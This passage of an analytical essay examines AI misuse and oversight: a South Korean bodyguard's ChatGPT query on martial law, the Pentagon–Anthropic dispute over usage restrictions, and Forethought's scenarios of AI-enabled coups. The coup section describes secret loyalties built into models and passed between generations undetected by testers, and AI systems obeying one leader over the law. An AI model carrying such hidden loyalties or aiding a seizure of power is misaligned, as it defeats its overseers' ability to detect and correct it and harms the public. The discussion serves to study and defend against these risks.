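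As with an election, a sudden rise in questions about the succession would mostly come from honest users, such as Iranians abroad translating news for their relatives. In wartime, more specific evidence deserves suspicion, such as an official in one institution writing as the spokesperson of another, or research credited to an institute that never published it.

### Whether the state and its opponents should face the same test

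Both sides hid who was behind their messages and kept files on people they wanted to influence or attack. Anthropic banned both, and it would be difficult for a provider to ban only one without deciding which side of Iranian politics deserved to win.

The best argument for treating the opposition more leniently is that it cannot campaign openly inside Iran. A supporter who posts under a real name may go to prison, while the state can speak openly through its own broadcasters and ministries. This is a good reason to tolerate anonymity, but it does not justify using a real activist's identity, because that shifts the risk from the writer to the activist and the activist's contacts without their consent.

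The Instagram accounts are a harder case. Leaving out the MEK's name may protect readers, since following an openly MEK account could be dangerous. But it also hides whose views they are reading, which is what the ICCO wanted its independent-looking voices to do. A provider could reasonably allow an anonymous page that states its political position but object to one that claims to be neutral news.

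Applying the same test of conduct to a state and an exiled group can still produce different estimates of harm, because only the state can arrest the opponents it lists. But the MEK-aligned files recorded the arrest histories of people within the state's reach, so a leak or a seized laptop could have let the police use the files against them. A provider therefore has to consider who else might get hold of a file, as well as what the actor could do with it.

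After a ban, providers often pass evidence to the authorities, but the authorities where the activist's contacts live are the people most likely to punish those contacts. In its account of the case, Anthropic says it banned the accounts and published the network's handles and websites, but does not mention warning the contacts. A warning would be hard to deliver safely, since a message from an American company could attract attention in Iran during a war.

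## South Korea in 2024: a question to ChatGPT on the night of martial law

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, which gives the armed forces powers that normally belong to civilian authorities. His decree banned all political activity, including meetings of lawmakers, according to Asia News Network's *South Korean ex-president Yoon Suk Yeol began preparations for martial law*. Commanders sent troops to the National Assembly and the National Election Commission, but the Assembly revoked the declaration within hours. In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection, and he has appealed.

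Lee Kwang-woo headed the bodyguard division of the Presidential Security Service. Gizmodo's *Investigators Say South Korean President's Bodyguard Asked ChatGPT About 'Martial Law'* reports that, according to investigators, he asked ChatGPT about "martial law", "declaration of martial law" and "dissolution of the National Assembly" at 8.30 pm, about two hours before Yoon declared martial law. Lee's lawyer did not deny that he had asked, but said the forensic examiners had the time wrong and that Lee had asked after the declaration.

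Investigators came across the question while examining how the Security Service had stopped them from arresting Yoon in January 2025. No AI company had raised the alarm. Lee seems to have used ChatGPT himself, rather than through vendors or front organisations as other actors did.

### When did Lee ask?

Examiners usually copy a device's storage and search the copy for traces of an app, such as saved conversations, browser history and temporary files. Most of these traces have timestamps. *Comparative Analysis and Utilization of Digital Forensic Artifacts from API-based and Standalone LLMs* describes a program that automatically extracts such traces from a copy of a Windows disk. The study found that models on a remote server and models that run on the user's own computer leave evidence that differs in where it is stored, what form it takes and how long it lasts.

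An examiner can misread a stored time because many systems use Coordinated Universal Time, which is nine hours behind Korean time. If an examiner mistook a UTC entry of 8.30 pm for Korean time, the real time would have been 5.30 am on 4 December, well after the declaration. An entry can also show when an app last opened or synchronised a conversation, rather than when the user typed it. These examples are hypothetical, since Gizmodo does not report which mistake the lawyer alleged.

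OpenAI's servers record the time of each request by their own clock, so the company's usage records could confirm or refute the time on the device. Examiners can also compare the entry with a phone call from the same few minutes, because the telephone network keeps its own record of the call. If Lee had used an open-weight model on his own computer, the first check would not have been possible.

On 9 July 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Lee to two and a half years in prison for obstructing Yoon's arrest (Han Su-hyeon, 2026, *'尹 체포방해' 당시 경호처 처·차장 1심 실형…법정구속*). The offence took place a month after martial law, so the court could convict him without deciding when he had used ChatGPT. Han's report does not mention the question, and the time is best treated as disputed.

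If the investigators are right about the time, Lee had probably heard that something was coming, but that would not prove that he helped plan it. A bodyguard might look up martial law because a superior told him to prepare, a colleague passed on a rumour, or he wanted to know whether an order would be legal. Gizmodo reports that in January Lee allegedly told his team to run out with submachine guns if investigators broke through a second gate. This is evidence of his loyalty to Yoon at that point, but we can infer little from it about what he knew in December.

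If the lawyer is right, the question is almost no evidence at all, because many people in South Korea had reason to look up the same words after Yoon spoke on television.

### A year of preparation

Even by the investigators' account, Lee asked the question only two hours before the declaration. Two teams of special counsel, prosecutors independent of the ordinary prosecution service, have concluded that preparations began about a year earlier.

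The first team dated the start of preparations to before October 2023. Financial News' *Special Prosecutor Team Says DCC Has Been Preparing for Martial Law* (2026) explains that this team relied on a notebook belonging to Roh Sang-won, a retired general. The notebook contained a memo on military appointments that matched a reshuffle in October 2023. The court that tried Yoon for insurrection did not accept the notebook as evidence, so the team's date is weakly supported.

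The second team got its date of November 2023 from questioning Kim Myung-soo, a retired admiral who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff. According to the Miami Herald's *Ex-President Yoon made preparations for martial law since late 2023* (2026), Kim said that Yoon asked him at a meeting on 29 November 2023 whether he would obey any order Yoon gave. Kim replied that he would follow just orders, and Yoon allegedly flew into a rage. Kim was recalling a conversation from two and a half years earlier, and a president could ask about loyalty without having martial law in mind. The special counsel's team said only that Yoon may have been trying to recruit senior officers.

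The team also found signs that the Defense Counterintelligence Command, the military's internal security agency, had been preparing since the first half of 2024. Its former chief, Yeo In-hyung, denies planning anything in advance. In testimony reported by Financial News, he described one November meeting as a relaxed dinner at which Yoon wore shorts and slippers. A court had found that another meeting that month involved five hours of planning, but Yeo said he had spent little more than an hour briefing the president on a spying case. In September 2026 a court sentenced Yeo to 18 years in prison and four other commanders to between nine and 15 years, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). The court found that they had sent the troops and organised teams to arrest politicians.

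In the latest ruling, on 4 December 2026, an appeals court sentenced Yoon to 23 years for ordering drones into Pyongyang to create a pretext for martial law. Park Tae-yeol (2026) reports in *윤석열 '평양 무인기' 2심에서 징역 23년, 7년 줄었다* that the court took seven years off the original sentence, partly because the flights had not harmed military interests.

This evidence consists mostly of conversations, appointments and military orders, and none of it came from an AI model. The people best placed to notice it were officers the plotters needed. The admiral had reason for concern a year before Lee's question, though he could not have known what Yoon would do.

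### What happened to the government's own records

Several officials are accused or convicted of destroying evidence after martial law failed. Police suspect Chung Jin-suk, Yoon's former chief of staff, of ordering staff to wipe about 1,000 computers at the presidential office. According to The Korea Times' *Police question ex-presidential chief of staff in martial law probe*, the alleged order came after the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. An outgoing administration can have a good reason to erase computers, to keep state secrets from its successors, so an investigator would ask whether anyone first copied the records the law requires the office to keep.

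Courts have disagreed over similar conduct involving the secure phones that the Security Service issued to Yoon and other officials. Park Jong-joon, then head of the service, approved a remote logout that deleted data from some of them. In May 2026 a court acquitted him, finding that he had followed the security manual (Financial News, *Former PSS chief Park Jong-jun acquitted in first trial*, 2026). In October an appeals court reversed the acquittal and sentenced him to a year in prison. It held that the data were evidence and that he had accepted their destruction by approving the logout (Seoul Shinmun, *'尹 비화폰 삭제' 박종준 전 경호처장, 2심 징역 1년…무죄 뒤집혀*, 2026).

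Park's deputy, Kim Seong-hun, faced a charge of telling staff, on Yoon's instructions, to delete military commanders' call records. According to Asia Business Daily, he had told reporters that he had no reason to give such an order because the system erased its data every two days. Automatic deletion is a sensible precaution against spies, but it may also erase evidence of a plot without anyone ordering it.

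After the Assembly ended martial law, Yoon's office also created a false document to make the declaration look lawful, and later destroyed it. This was among the charges against Yoon in the case that ended in July 2026, when the Supreme Court confirmed his seven-year sentence, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court finalizes 7-year sentence for ex-President Yoon* (2026).

Investigators could not always get the records that survived. Police tried to seize a Presidential Security Service server but left with nothing after a standoff of more than seven hours. Asia Business Daily's *Police Withdraw After Over 7 Hours Standoff with Presidential Security Service* explains that South Korean law forbids searches of places that hold military secrets unless the person in charge consents. The rule protects real secrets, but here it let the Security Service, which was itself under investigation,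 decide what investigators could see.

Some internal records survived. Prime Minister Han Duck-soo had testified that he did not know about the martial law proclamation until the cabinet met to lift it. But Asia Business Daily reports that security camera footage from the presidential office showed him reading martial law documents. In January 2026 a court convicted him of taking part in the rebellion and sentenced him to 23 years in prison.

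### Why copies outside the government matter

A chief of staff who has a thousand office computers wiped still cannot delete a record on an AI company's servers in another country, and would find it hard to backdate one. There is no public evidence that anyone used ChatGPT to draft the false declaration document, but if an aide had, OpenAI's records would have shown that the text was written after martial law, whatever date the aide put at the top.

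Phone companies, banks and email services have long held records of this kind. An AI provider's records can reveal more about intentions, as they did in the Malaysian case. A phone bill shows that a bodyguard called the defence minister at 8.30 pm, but not what they discussed.

These copies are also temporary. OpenAI keeps API customers' logs for up to 30 days by default, so a log of a question from 3 December would have expired by early January. Police did not obtain Lee's secure phone until February, according to Asia Business Daily's *Police Secure Secret Phones of Security Chief and Security Headquarters Director*. The ChatGPT app normally keeps conversations for longer, but users can delete them. Investigators who want such a record therefore have to ask the provider within days to preserve it, and they need a legal way to obtain it.

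South Korea's investigators found the question without a warning from the provider, but only months later, after the Assembly had suspended Yoon from office. They had to overcome resistance from the president's guards to investigate. If martial law had held, nobody might have been free to search Lee's device for the evidence.

### How likely is it that someone who asks is an insider?

An alert at 8.30 pm would have been far more useful than a discovery the following year. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider flags every South Korean user who asks about martial law and dissolving the Assembly. On the day of a planned self-coup, 3,000 users ask out of curiosity or for coursework or legal research, and so do four insiders who know about the plan. The provider flags 3,004 people, so the chance that a given flagged user is an insider is 4 ÷ 3,004, or 0.13%.

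If the provider can tell which users work for the state's security bodies and checks only those 2,000 people, it finds that the same four insiders asked, along with one colleague who had an innocent reason. The chance that a user who asked is one of the four is now 4 ÷ 5, or 80%.

The provider does better in the second case because insiders make up a larger share of the group it starts with. One in 500 of the security staff is an insider, compared with one in 2.5 million of all users. The question itself is no stronger as evidence, since its strength depends on how much likelier an insider is to ask it than anyone else in the group. If the country has 10 million ordinary users and 3,000 of them ask, that is 0.03%. All four insiders ask, so an insider is about 3,300 times as likely to ask as an ordinary user. Among the security staff, one of the 1,996 innocent people asks, so an insider is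 only about 2,000 times as likely to ask.

The 80% also depends heavily on the day and on what else is happening.

| Group and period | Innocent people who ask | Insiders who ask | Chance that a flagged person is an insider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All users, on the day of the plot | 3,000 | 4 | 0.13% |
| Security staff, on the same day | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| Security staff, on the same day, during a course on emergency law | 20 | 4 | 17% |
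| Security staff, just after a public declaration | 500 | 4 | 0.8% |
| Security staff, over a whole year with one innocent question a day | 365 | 4 | 1.1% |

The figure for the whole year is the most realistic one for a provider, which does not know in advance which day matters. Everyone it flags on any other day is innocent. The figure for the period after a declaration shows why the dispute over Lee's timing is so important, since the same question from the same bodyguard is strong evidence before the declaration and almost none after it.

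The example also assumes that every insider consults a chatbot. Plotters with a military lawyer or an old decree to copy may never need one, so a day without alerts would not mean that the country was safe.

### The danger of identifying officials

To get from 0.13% to 80%, the provider would have to know which of its users are bodyguards, soldiers and intelligence officers. It could infer this from work email addresses or conversations, or a government could supply a list. Such a list would be valuable to foreign spies and to anyone who wanted to attack the president.

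It could also help a president who was planning a self-coup. An officer who asks whether soldiers may refuse to enter the parliament could equally be a plotter looking for obstacles or the person most likely to refuse. If the government that supplied the list also received the alerts, the president could learn which officers had doubts and replace them before giving the order. The admiral told Yoon directly that he would follow only just orders. A junior officer might raise the same doubt with a chatbot because it seems private.

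Deciding who should receive an alert would have been just as hard in December 2024. The military's counterintelligence agency would normally be an obvious choice, but the special counsel now suspects it of preparing for martial law. JURIST's *Former South Korea PM sentenced to 23 years* notes that police joined the troops at the Assembly and the election offices, and the prime minister was helping Yoon hold a formally valid cabinet meeting.

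The Assembly would have been better to warn, because it had the power to end martial law and its members could have gathered early. But if a foreign company warned lawmakers about a named presidential bodyguard because of one question, it could start a political crisis over what might have been coursework for a training course. A warning without names would protect officials who had asked for innocent reasons, but lawmakers could do little with it except stay near the building that evening.

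## The Pentagon and Anthropic: military use through contractors

When Lee Kwang-woo asked ChatGPT about martial law, OpenAI would have recorded the question on servers outside the South Korean government's control. If an American soldier asks an AI model a question on a classified network, the company that made the model may have no record of it. Anthropic was in that position in January 2026, when American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela, reportedly with some help from its model Claude. By March, Anthropic was suing the Pentagon, the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War. They disagreed about whether a company that supplies a model can forbid certain military uses of it.

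### How Claude reached classified networks

Claude reached the military through intermediaries. In November 2024 Anthropic announced a partnership with Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and Palantir, a data company that mainly serves governments and defence customers. SiliconANGLE (2024) explains that customers on Palantir's platform could use Claude through an Amazon service hosted on Palantir's secure infrastructure. Both companies were accredited to handle information classified up to one level below top secret. According to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024), the partners expected Claude to speed up document review and help officials make urgent decisions, but not to make those decisions for them.

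From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, through partner platforms. The main public record of this arrangement is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled on part of the dispute. The Pentagon's security agency had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Defence contractors also built Claude into their own products, so officials could use it inside another company's software.

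### What Anthropic could see

The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that scan for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. These safeguards can obstruct legitimate government work. In 2025 the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem. Claude Gov has a more limited safeguard, which cannot block anything and only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic has no access to these scores.

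Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot alter a model or shut it down after delivery. To change how Claude behaves, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the cloud companies and the Pentagon test before approving it for operations. Lin's order treats these facts as undisputed.

The restrictions on military use existed only in the contract. In January 2026 the terms for Pentagon platforms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic could not enforce either ban technically, so it would probably have learned of a breach only if someone had reported it.

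Even someone with access to the prompts might have struggled to tell whether a use was allowed. Scientific American asks whether Claude, running inside Palantir's systems, could identify persons of interest without anyone at Anthropic knowing where analysis ended and targeting began. A system that lists targets for an officer to approve is not fully autonomous, but it may differ little from one that is if the officer approves every name within seconds.

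### The Venezuelan operation

American forces captured Maduro on 3 January 2026. On 13 February The Wall Street Journal reported that they had used Claude in the operation through Palantir. Reuters repeated the claim in *US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) but could not immediately verify it. *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (Axios, 2026) cites two sources who said the same. The use of Claude is therefore likely but unconfirmed. The Journal said it was unclear how the forces had used the model, and its role could have been anything from translating documents to helping plan the raid.

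Anthropic and the Pentagon were already arguing over the terms of use when somebody at Anthropic asked a question about the operation, which made relations worse. There are three versions of that question:

- People familiar with the matter told the Journal that an Anthropic employee asked a counterpart at Palantir how the military had deployed the model, according to SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*.
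- A senior official told Axios that Anthropic asked whether the raid had used its software, and that this caused real concern across the department.
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in a court declaration that an Anthropic executive had questioned the propriety of the use.

The first two are requests for information, while the third is an objection. The government's records do not show which is right, because they do not show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Both sides agreed that the military had kept to the terms. Michael said in his own memorandum that the contract clearly permitted the use, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

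The Pentagon had some reason for concern. A company that makes part of a weapons system does not normally ask after a raid what its part did, and careless talk about a secret operation can endanger people. But a provider that cannot see prompts has few other ways to find out whether a customer is respecting its contract. The Pentagon later cited the question as a reason to distrust Anthropic, which discouraged other providers from asking similar questions.

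### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

The negotiations had started before the raid. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Amodei argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful and still dangerous. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. Better models could remove the objection about weapons, but they would make the one about surveillance more serious.

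On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put the phrase "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the wording. If it refused, he said, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, on the grounds that Anthropic was essential to national security. These threats are hard to reconcile, because a government has little reason to force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying it.

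Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He made the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael, who had just described Anthropic as hostile in the memorandum supporting the designation, emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close".

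### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. They reached opposite results.

| | Section 3252 of the military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
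| Ruling | Set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026 |
| Position in late November 2026 | Set aside, with years of appeals possible | In force, with a request for a rehearing pending |

Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it in public. She also found serious procedural faults. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the same time. The Pentagon had prepared almost all of its supporting documents after Hegseth announced the result.

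The government also changed its account of the risk. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic could alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the danger that a future version might contain something harmful. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands, so the only difference was the government's lack of trust in Anthropic.

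The appeals court in Washington accepted a version of the second argument. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. The judges held that it did not matter under the 2018 law whether the company's intentions were good. They also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, rather than for its views on AI policy.

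Michael's email of 4 March is strong evidence that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage. It is weaker evidence on whether Hegseth was punishing speech or pressing for a contract term, because an official could want the deal in either case. Lin's finding also rests on the memorandum, which listed the company's hostility "through the press" among the reasons for the designation. That makes it hard to believe the public criticism played no part.

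Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the appeals ruling. She argued that Congress intended the law to cover deceptive acts, not a supplier that openly states its restrictions. She warned that the next provider would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Leon Panetta, a former director of the CIA, and other former national security officials supported the request (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree to the request, because since 2018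 it had reversed three major panel rulings that had favoured the executive.

The Pentagon can meanwhile keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on those systems. Lin struck down the wider orders, including the ban on unrelated business with Anthropic. The break was never complete, even inside the Pentagon. In April, news outlets reported that NASA and the National Security Agency, the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications, had started using Anthropic's Mythos model.

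### The terms other providers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that agreement as theatre. He was judging a rival's deal on the day he lost his own, so his opinion is weak evidence about how well the safeguard works.

On 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to put their AI systems on classified networks. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) names OpenAI, Google and SpaceX among them. Hegseth's January order covered every AI contract, so these companies probably accepted "any lawful use" in some form. He had told Amodei that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. But some OpenAI and Google employees did share them, and filed in a personal capacity a brief supporting Anthropic, according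 to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

A provider that accepts the phrase can still build technical safeguards into its model. One advantage of these over Anthropic's contract is that a model can refuse a request even when nobody at the company can see it. But a model asked to match two lists of names usually cannot check whether a court has approved the search.

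### Who should have the last word

The government's best argument is about accountability, since voters can remove a president but not the board of an AI company. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the bans. An officer with drones approaching a base does not have time for that call. The company might also be wrong about the law, or have political aims of its own. An elected government resisting a coup should not have to persuade a supplier that the emergency is real.

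This is a good argument for letting the Pentagon choose a different supplier, but a much weaker one for barring a shipping firm with a navy contract from using Claude to write its invoices, as Hegseth's announcement would have done. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to switch suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the change.

The argument for the restrictions is that "lawful" is open to interpretation. The government's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, often in secret, and a court may not review their decision for years. Officials can also invent a legal basis afterwards, as Yoon's office did with its false document. A specific ban on mass surveillance leaves less room for interpretation. Officials who want to remove it also have to ask somebody outside the government, who may refuse publicly.

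In February, people outside the Pentagon learned that it wanted the restriction on domestic surveillance removed. This gave legislators and journalists a reason to ask whether anyone planned such surveillance. It was not evidence of a plan, since Hegseth wanted the same wording in every AI contract.

The contract was a much weaker check on actual use. If a unit had ignored the ban, nobody at Anthropic would have been alerted. Restrictions like these are most useful when an official is honest enough to ask for a change, or when an employee of the agency or a contractor recognises a breach and is willing to report it. After the appeals ruling, providers may be less willing to insist on them.

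### Changes in access that would merit review

A reviewer inside the government can examine things the provider cannot, such as changes in who uses the model and for what. Four kinds of change deserve attention, though each can have an ordinary explanation.

A new unit starting to use the model is weak evidence of misuse. The Pentagon wants AI across the whole department, so most new users are accountants, mechanics and planners. There is more reason to look closer if the unit is responsible for internal security or for guarding political leaders, particularly if its commander has recently changed.

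Someone may connect the model to data about people inside the country. The military holds a lot of such data for good reasons, such as paying its staff and treating veterans. Phone locations, voter files and lists of protest attendees are further from its normal work.

Someone may also remove a restriction from a contract. This can be routine, since contracts change often and a department with dozens of suppliers has good reason to want the same terms from each. The removal matters more if it applies to a single unit, or if nobody can say what task the restriction prevented.

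Unusual urgency is the hardest sign to interpret. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days, and the war with Iran began the day after his deadline. Preparations for war could explain the hurry, but few people would have been allowed to know about them. Judge Lin found no urgency that justified acting before Anthropic could respond, while the judges in Washington accepted that the Pentagon needed to move quickly.

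Several changes made at once are more informative than any one of them alone. Suppose an army office tells a contractor on Thursday to add 400 users from a unit that has never used the model, connect the model to a state's driving licence records and switch off the limit on searches for named people, all by Monday. If a hurricane is due on Sunday, the unit may be trying to find residents who need help to evacuate, but if a disputed election result is due on Monday, the same order could be preparation for mass arrests, as in some coup scenarios researchers have described.

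A reviewer could tell the two apart without reading every prompt. The relief operation would have a request from the state's governor, the state's permission to use the records and an end date for the access. It would also search by address, because the storm threatens everyone on a street. Searching for a list of names would need another explanation.

### What secrecy hides from each reviewer

| Reviewer | What it can examine | What secrecy can hide from it |
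| --- | --- | --- |
| Contracting office | Changes to the contract, prices, numbers of users, deadlines | The prompts, the operation and the reason for a rush |
| Inspector general | Internal records, contractors' files, interviews with staff | Operational plans and intelligence, if the secretary blocks the inquiry |
| Congress | Budgets, legally required notices, classified briefings | Programmes that the executive discloses to only a few senior members |
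| Courts | Evidence in a case, including classified documents read in private | Uses that nobody knows to sue over, and evidence withheld as a state secret |

Of these, only the contracting office routinely sees a change before it takes effect. In the invented example, a contracting officer would see the 400 users and the Monday deadline, and could delay the order until somebody explained it. But contracting officers work for the department they are checking, and a superior can tell them they are not cleared to know the reason.

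Inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside government departments, are best placed to find out what a unit did. They could start with Claude Gov's risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. An inspector general could ask whoever runs the platform for the scores, then read the prompts behind the highest ones. The defence secretary can stop an inquiry that needs sensitive operational plans or intelligence, but the inspector general must then tell Congress. The president can also dismiss an inspector general, as Trump did with the Pentagon's in January 2025.

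Congress depends heavily on what the executive tells it. The law behind the first designation required Hegseth to explain his decision to several committees. According to Lin's order, Hegseth's letters did not describe any milder measures the Pentagon had considered, and Congress did not ask for more information. For the most secret programmes, the Pentagon may brief only a few senior members, who cannot discuss the briefings publicly or with most of their colleagues.

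Congress can also set rules in advance. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill in June 2026 to keep humans in charge of lethal force. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). In October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include robust safeguards in the bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. Such a rule binds every supplier and outlasts any one contract, so it addresses the objection that a private company should not set limits for the military. Someone would still need access to classified records to check that the military was obeying it.

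Courts obtained more information about the Anthropic dispute than anyone else outside the government. Lin's case brought out the emails, the shifting explanations and Michael's double role. These facts came out because Anthropic could afford to sue and knew that the Pentagon had harmed it. A person whose name appears in a secret surveillance system has neither advantage. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it could not show that the government had intercepted their communications.

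Neither court had to decide how Claude was used in Venezuela. The people who know work for the military or its contractors. An inspector general has the best chance of any reviewer of questioning them, but the secretary can overrule the inspector general.

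## Coup scenarios in which the people in charge control the AI

A defence secretary who can overrule an inspector general still needs soldiers to carry out an unlawful order, and soldiers can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove that obstacle. Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy, published the paper.

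The people of most concern in these scenarios are heads of state, military officials and AI company executives. They control powerful AI as part of their jobs, so they don't need the vendors and front organisations that other actors used to hide their involvement. A provider's misuse team would also struggle to investigate them, because it might be investigating the head of its own company or the company's largest customer.

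### Why a coup needs so many people

Few soldiers want to fight their own comrades, so during a coup most of them try to work out which side will win and join it. Naunihal Singh makes this his main argument in *Seizing Power*, which Davidson summarised in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Plotters capture a radio station, announce that the senior generals support them and hope nobody contradicts them. A tenth of the army can be enough if the rest believe the outcome is already decided.

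After a coup, the new rulers need the rest of society to keep working. Davidson cited a military regime in Ghana that became so unpopular it handed power back. A president who stages a self-coup also needs cooperation, which may be why Yoon allegedly sounded out an admiral a year before he declared martial law. Mature democracies rarely have military coups, because most soldiers would refuse to take part and expect their colleagues to refuse too.

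The same need for cooperation restrains arms manufacturers. Davidson knew of no weapons company that had used its own products to seize power. A company that tried would need trained soldiers to operate the weapons, and its rivals would have to join in or stand aside. Neither obstacle would remain if AI operated the weapons and one company supplied all the AI.

### How AI could take their place

One of the three risk factors Forethought identifies is singular loyalty, in which an AI workforce openly follows one leader's orders. In one of its scenarios, an army facing a rival power hurriedly buys robots to replace soldiers. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority when the two conflict. Training them to obey the head of state can look proper because the head of state is often also the commander-in-chief. A similar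 problem could arise in a ministry if an AI system replaces officials, who can delay, leak or refuse an order. The system might make only a minimal legal check.

Another scenario involves secret loyalty, a hidden disposition built into a model to serve a particular person or group. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, by researchers including Davidson, distinguishes narrow loyalties from broad ones. A narrow loyalty might produce one fixed action in one situation, while a model with a broad loyalty would look for ways to help its beneficiary in every conversation. Forethought worries most that a chief executive could order the AI systems that do the company's AI research to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would pass it on until one of them ran military equipment. The army's testers would see only that last model, long after the original tampering.

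The remaining factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities, such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy. Rising costs could reduce the number of companies at the frontier, and a government might merge those that remain into a single project. Inside a company, an executive could cite productivity to demand unrestricted access to the strongest model.

Forethought combines all three in a story set in 2030. Nathan Reeves, the head of a centralised American AI project, replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to Reeves. These systems build a secret loyalty into everything they design, including military drones and tanks. No outside organisation can detect it, because none has comparable AI. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders robots to surround the White House.

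A real plot might need much less. Davidson told AXRP that a president with a loyal robot army would not need a brilliant strategy, because the strategy would be obvious. Even one loyal robot in ten might be enough if the other nine did nothing during the crisis. Davidson was much less sure that exclusive access would be enough on its own. Its most likely use would be to work out how to get loyal systems into the army.

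### What present models permit

According to Forethought, all three factors depend on AI far more advanced than the models of April 2025. Forethought assumed systems that surpass the best human experts at planning, hacking and weapons development, and in some scenarios robots that can fully replace soldiers. A robot coup also requires that an army has already deployed these robots widely. Secretly building a private army would require still more, because AI would have to design the weapons and run the factories without workers who might report it.

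Some of the other conditions are closer to being met. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase as of November 2026. By August it led 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. People still set the overall direction and decided whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues are mainly concerned that AI systems with goals of their own might take over this work, but an executive with bad intentions would also benefit if fewer human colleagues could notice what they were doing.

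Secret loyalties are at an earlier stage. Researchers have built narrow ones into small models, but Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judge in *AI Integrity* that current models lack the awareness and independence to scheme on someone's behalf across many situations. They expect this may change soon.

Authoritarian consolidation requires the least progress in AI. Governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use fully, and Forethought warns that cheap AI labour would let them watch more people and enforce laws selectively against opponents. The Chinese offices that used Claude to compile files on critics were already saving labour, although police would still have had to make any arrests.

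### Misuse by a provider's own staff

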